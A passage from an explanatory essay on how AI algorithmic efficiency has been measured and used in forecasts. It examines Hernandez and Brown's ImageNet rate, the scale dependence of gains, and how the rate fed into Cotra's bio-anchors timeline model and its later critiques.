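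Regressions on published models can be biased because laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes to data some of the gain from algorithms and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if they use less data. In Whitfill's simulation, based on the dataset sizes of real language models, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much algorithms differ within a year, which is unknown. Whitfill recommends experiments as one solution, and Hernandez and Brown came closer to an experiment by mostly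 retraining networks under similar conditions.

### The baseline

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the threshold. EfficientNet-b0's gain is 61-fold over VGG-11, a 2014 network that needed more compute than AlexNet. That gain took about five years, so the compute required halved roughly every ten months. The gain over GoogLeNet, also from 2014, is 10-fold, with a halving time of 17 months. Hernandez and Brown avoid the inflated 61-fold figure by measuring from the first network to reach the threshold.

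The 44-fold figure leaves out AlexNet's own gain over earlier methods, so Hernandez and Brown argue that it may greatly underestimate progress in image classification. To show how large such unmeasured gains could be, they imagine scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. They guess that this could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

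Hernandez and Brown then extend the comparison back to when brute-force search was the only method available for many problems. Modern algorithms are astronomically more efficient than that. Because the gains are much smaller after a capability first appears, they infer that efficiency may often improve faster before that point.

The argument is convincing about the direction of the error but gives little indication of its size. The 1,000-fold figure is a guess, and the limiting case depends on how far back one goes. An older method may also stop improving before it reaches the threshold, leaving no finite ratio to report. Hernandez and Brown recognise that such comparisons can produce numbers without much meaning, and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute. They suggest that scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to such curves, could be used to estimate the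 compute needed for training runs too expensive to carry out.

### The scale of compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and revised their results in November 2026. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. They held loss fixed instead of accuracy. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

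Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing modern components with older ones one at a time. Most of the gains from the modern components were modest. Moving the normalization step to an earlier position in each layer saved a factor of 1.87, a newer optimizer 1.67, and a better way of encoding word positions 1.44. All the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to an early Transformer, multiply to a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but comparing the modern Transformer directly with the LSTM showed only 7.9-fold. They suspect that an old part does more harm in a modern system than it did in the system it was made for. The same effect may explain why the separate gains from sparsity and batch normalization in image networks multiply to more than the total gain.

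Next, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted the formula

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that they assume no model can avoid. A larger α means that extra compute helps more. They found 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with components from around 2017, and 0.093 for the modern one. Setting the losses of the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer equal shows that the LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore roughly doubles its advantage, which is 29-fold at 10^17 FLOPs. This is a scale-dependent improvement. The later changes to the Transformer barely altered α, so their combined benefit is small and similar at every scale.

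Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a training budget typical of 2023. At that scale, they attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 to improvements that work equally well at any scale. Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, less than the 22,000-fold that an earlier study estimated from published models. At 10^15 FLOPs, the researchers can account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding other studies' estimates for improvements they didn't test.

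The total is much less certain than the finding that the gap widens. It comes from extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can put it anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves agree with the experiments at 10^16 FLOPs. In the abstract for a 2026 conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. They also note that researchers have tuned large Transformers far more than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

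If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, and more data can't remove that dependence. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, trained with exponentially growing compute. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year even without any new inventions, because each larger compute budget widens the gap. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold.

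The second measurement shows no progress only if mixture-of-experts models have the same 2-fold advantage at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found the advantage grows with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOPs, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. If the advantage does grow, the second measurement would show some progress too, but the two rates would still differ.

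For images, this means that 44-fold may apply only to small training runs. The compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023 is about 25,000 times AlexNet's training compute. Because the target is AlexNet-level accuracy, the 44-fold figure fully counts methods that help only small networks but captures little of the gain from methods that help mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test image classifiers, so neither the size nor the direction of the error is known. The regression by Erdil and Besiroglu can't settle it, because their formula for effective compute gives a year of progress the same value at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later study of progress across many tests, can't settle it either, because its starting models cover too narrow a range of compute to analyse scale dependence.

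Scale may matter for images too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy shrank a Vision Transformer, a type of network that does very well at large scale, to the compute of a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, and it performed poorly. There is a similar hint in Hernandez and Brown's own data. Their shrunken ResNet-50, a newer design than GoogLeNet, needed only about 8% less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but the full-size ResNet-50 reached a much higher final accuracy than GoogLeNet.

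## What happened when forecasters used the rate

Hernandez and Brown combined their result with OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute", which found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They used 25 instead of 44 because the estimate ends in 2018, when ShuffleNet v2 still held the efficiency record.

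The product estimates how much more compute researchers would have needed to reach the results of 2018 by enlarging the models of 2012, with more parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". By this estimate, they would have needed 7.5 million times as many FLOPs as the largest runs of 2012 used, or 25 times as many as the largest runs of 2018.

This assumes that a gain measured on small image classifiers also applies to the largest systems of the time, such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five. Hernandez and Brown call this the more speculative part of their paper. They think 25 is probably too low, because translation improved faster and because a first-time achievement may involve an unmeasured gain of 100-fold or more. They admit that image recognition may be unrepresentative, but expect this to matter less than those two reasons. Gundlach and colleagues later found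 that gains in language models depend on scale. If that is also true here, the 25-fold gain may not apply to larger systems, because it was measured on training runs no larger than AlexNet's.

The 300,000 figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI later found that "AI and Compute" had overstated the growth, and that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published it. The 300,000 figure matters more for the total than the efficiency figure does, because algorithms contribute only about a fifth of the 7.5 million on a logarithmic scale.

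Hernandez and Brown declined to predict whether the trends would continue. They suggested a modest update towards faster progress in the short term, but a potentially large one in the long term if efficiency kept improving at a similar rate.

### From a compute requirement to a date

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used the rate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report of more than 200 pages. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how many FLOPs it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, then looked for the year in which somebody could afford it:

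FLOPs needed with 2020 algorithms / efficiency gain since 2020 ≤ dollars spent × FLOPs per dollar.

Algorithmic progress lowers the amount of compute required, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount a developer can buy. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a million-fold. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

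The requirement comes from six biological "anchors". The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor is the computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Three neural-network anchors assume a model that uses about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in their horizon, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before it is clear whether a change has helped. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

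Cotra gave each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress and a cap on the total gain:

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOPs needed in 2020 | Halving time | Cap on total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short-horizon network | 15% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
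| Long-horizon network | 20% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Later summaries usually give the halving time as two to three years, a range that leaves out the lifetime anchor.

All of these halving times are longer than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found, although their paper was Cotra's main source. Her other source was a colleague's reading of Grace's 2013 report, which suggested 13 to 36 months. Cotra lengthened the halving times because both sources covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks that many researchers could optimise directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come from work on other tasks. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. In passages that Hadshar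 quotes, Cotra adds that there should be less room to reduce an anchor's requirement if it is already low, which explains the slower rates and lower caps near the top of the table.

These are reasonable arguments, but Hernandez and Brown had argued for a correction in the opposite direction, because their method leaves out the gains that first make a capability possible. A transformative model would be such a capability. Their paper also included a faster rate for translation, a task closer to language modelling. The gain there was 61-fold over three years, or 3.9× a year. Counting only one Seq2Seq network reduces it to 12-fold, which is still 2.3× a year, compared with 1.68× for images.

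Cotra wrote that, of the model's four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She also said there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she had lowered the bar and now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough. She also gave more weight to short horizons and multiplied her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by almost ten. She argued that growing investment could speed up research beyond the old trend, but none of her updates simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, as a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten later pointed out.

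### How much of the error came from ImageNet

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who had compared newer data from Epoch AI with a successor to Cotra's model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, but they assumed that algorithms improve by about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3×. Alexander concluded that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project."

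Small differences in a yearly rate compound. The table below shows the gain after ten years at Cotra's rate, the ImageNet rate and Epoch AI's rate. The last two columns give a rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOPs to train, and the anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOPs is 3 × 10^11 times as much. Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, physical compute grows about 1.87× a year.

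| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain after ten years | Years to close the gap, no cap | Years to close the gap, 1,000-fold cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra, approximately) | 14-fold | 30 | 31 |
| 1.68× (ImageNet) | 180-fold | 23 | 31 |
| 3× (Epoch AI) | 59,000-fold | 15 | 31 |

Cotra's adjustment accounts for the step from 180-fold to 14-fold, a factor of 13. The remaining factor of about 330 is the difference between the ImageNet rate and Epoch AI's. On a logarithmic scale, about 30% of the error comes from the adjustment and 70% from the ImageNet figure. In years, without a cap, the two contribute about equally, seven from the adjustment and eight from the ImageNet figure, because each further increase in the rate saves less time.

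The last column suggests that the cap mattered more than either. Algorithms can supply at most a 1,000-fold gain, so chips and budgets have to supply the remaining factor of 3 × 10^8, which takes 31 years. That is true whether algorithms reach the cap after 26 years, at 1.3× a year, or after six, at 3×. This calculation uses one anchor's median and a hard cap, and it ignores the rapid growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, so the dates mean little. Still, it casts doubt on Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, because that would have required changing the caps as well as the rate.

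In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong track records, for predictions on existential risk. One question was how far training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by 2024 and by 2030. Hadshar, working with the institute, converted the answers into a halving time for Cotra's model. As in Cotra's own test, lengthening the halving time barely changed the model's output, and the caps may be part of the reason.

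Crox's results also suggest that algorithms were only part of the problem. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, the date Alexander reports for Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, Crox also had to assume that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate a few percent of AI research, which lowers the compute needed for the rest.

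The share of the error due to algorithms also depends on whose figures for total growth in effective compute one uses. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but that it grew 10.7×. By his figures, algorithms explain about three quarters of the shortfall. Crox gives 2.5× for Davidson's model and about 12× for the real trend, which reduces the share to about half. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to roughly 2.5×.

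#### Was AlexNet too easy a target?

Alexander attributes the slow ImageNet rate to AlexNet-level accuracy being an easy task with little room left to improve, while frontier AI is a hard one. The evidence for this is the tenfold variation that Erdil and Besiroglu reported, but almost all of that variation comes from one accuracy level that their model could not reach. Their halving time for a target slightly easier than AlexNet's level is equivalent to 2.9× a year, which is almost Epoch AI's rate, so the easy target can't be the main explanation. Differences in the data and method are more likely explanations, along with the move from images to language.

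Cotra's model also allowed too little for error in the rate. She spread the 2020 requirement over many orders of magnitude, but *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she entered the forecasts that turn it into a date as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, argued that this made the model overconfident. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

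### The estimates that replaced it

Epoch AI's 3× a year is close to the result of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well language models predict the text in two standard datasets, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. They fitted scaling laws with added terms for the passage of time, and found that the compute needed to predict the text equally well halved about every 8 months, an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year.

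The 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 64× to 1.5× a year. It includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months but narrowly excludes Cotra's two years for the heaviest anchor. The newer study therefore changed the best estimate a lot without ruling out the 16-month rate.

Like any regression on published models, this one is open to the selection bias that Whitfill described in the forum post *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. A speculative calculation in the post gives weak evidence that Epoch AI's estimate is nine times too high.

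Adding up the gains from known inventions also tends to give lower estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts designs with a 2-fold or perhaps 3-fold gain, and a group of smaller changes with about 3-fold in total. At 3× a year, progress would match their combined gain in two years. Better training data and longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, could explain some of the difference.

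Later estimates are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) places models and tests on a single scale, so researchers can compare two models that were never run on the same test. Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given position on that scale falls by a factor of about 6 each year, halving every 4.6 months.

The same month, Aaron Scher estimated that once a model has reached a capability, the training compute needed to match it falls by 16× to 60× a year, halving every two to three months. Scher called this "catch-up" progress. Hernandez and Brown measured something similar with AlexNet, but Scher used recent language models and much shorter periods.

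One objection is that a few inefficient models drive Scher's result. If the first model to reach a level wasted compute, later ones look better than they should. Using VGG-11 as the baseline, for example, would have made EfficientNet's gain 61-fold instead of 44-fold. Leaving out one model at a time and a rerun of the analysis both gave evidence against the simple form of this objection, but they also showed how much a comparison can depend on the later model. In the series that starts from Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, a key data point was EXAONE 4.0, a later model with only 1.2 billion parameters. If a small model like this learned from the outputs of a larger one, its total omits the larger model's compute, just as EfficientNet's omits the compute used for architecture search.

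### Why the rates are not interchangeable

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | 1.68 | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of two standard text collections | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Position on a combined scale of many tests | 6 | 4.6 months |
| Scher | A capability level that an earlier model reached | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |

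The estimates in this table measure different things, so together they don't show one quantity speeding up. For example, post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant) can help a model answer test questions without making it much better at predicting text. It should therefore raise the estimates based on benchmarks more than the one based on text prediction. In 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still listed the rate of progress in post-training as an open problem.

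Reasoning models cause another difficulty because they work through a problem at length before answering. The extra compute they use on every answer means a smaller training run can reach the same score. Measured by training FLOPs alone, this looks like a pure gain in efficiency. The problem hardly arises for AlexNet and EfficientNet, since EfficientNet also needs fewer operations to classify an image.

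Multiplying physical compute by 6× or 60× a year gives a meaningful total only if the compute requirement refers to the same kind of performance as the rate, and the gain holds at the scale of the forecast. Cotra needed to know how fast the requirement falls for something nobody has yet built. Scher's method, like Hernandez and Brown's, can measure a gain only after a model has reached the target. The regressions can extrapolate to levels that older methods never reached, but the results depend on the fitted curves still holding there.
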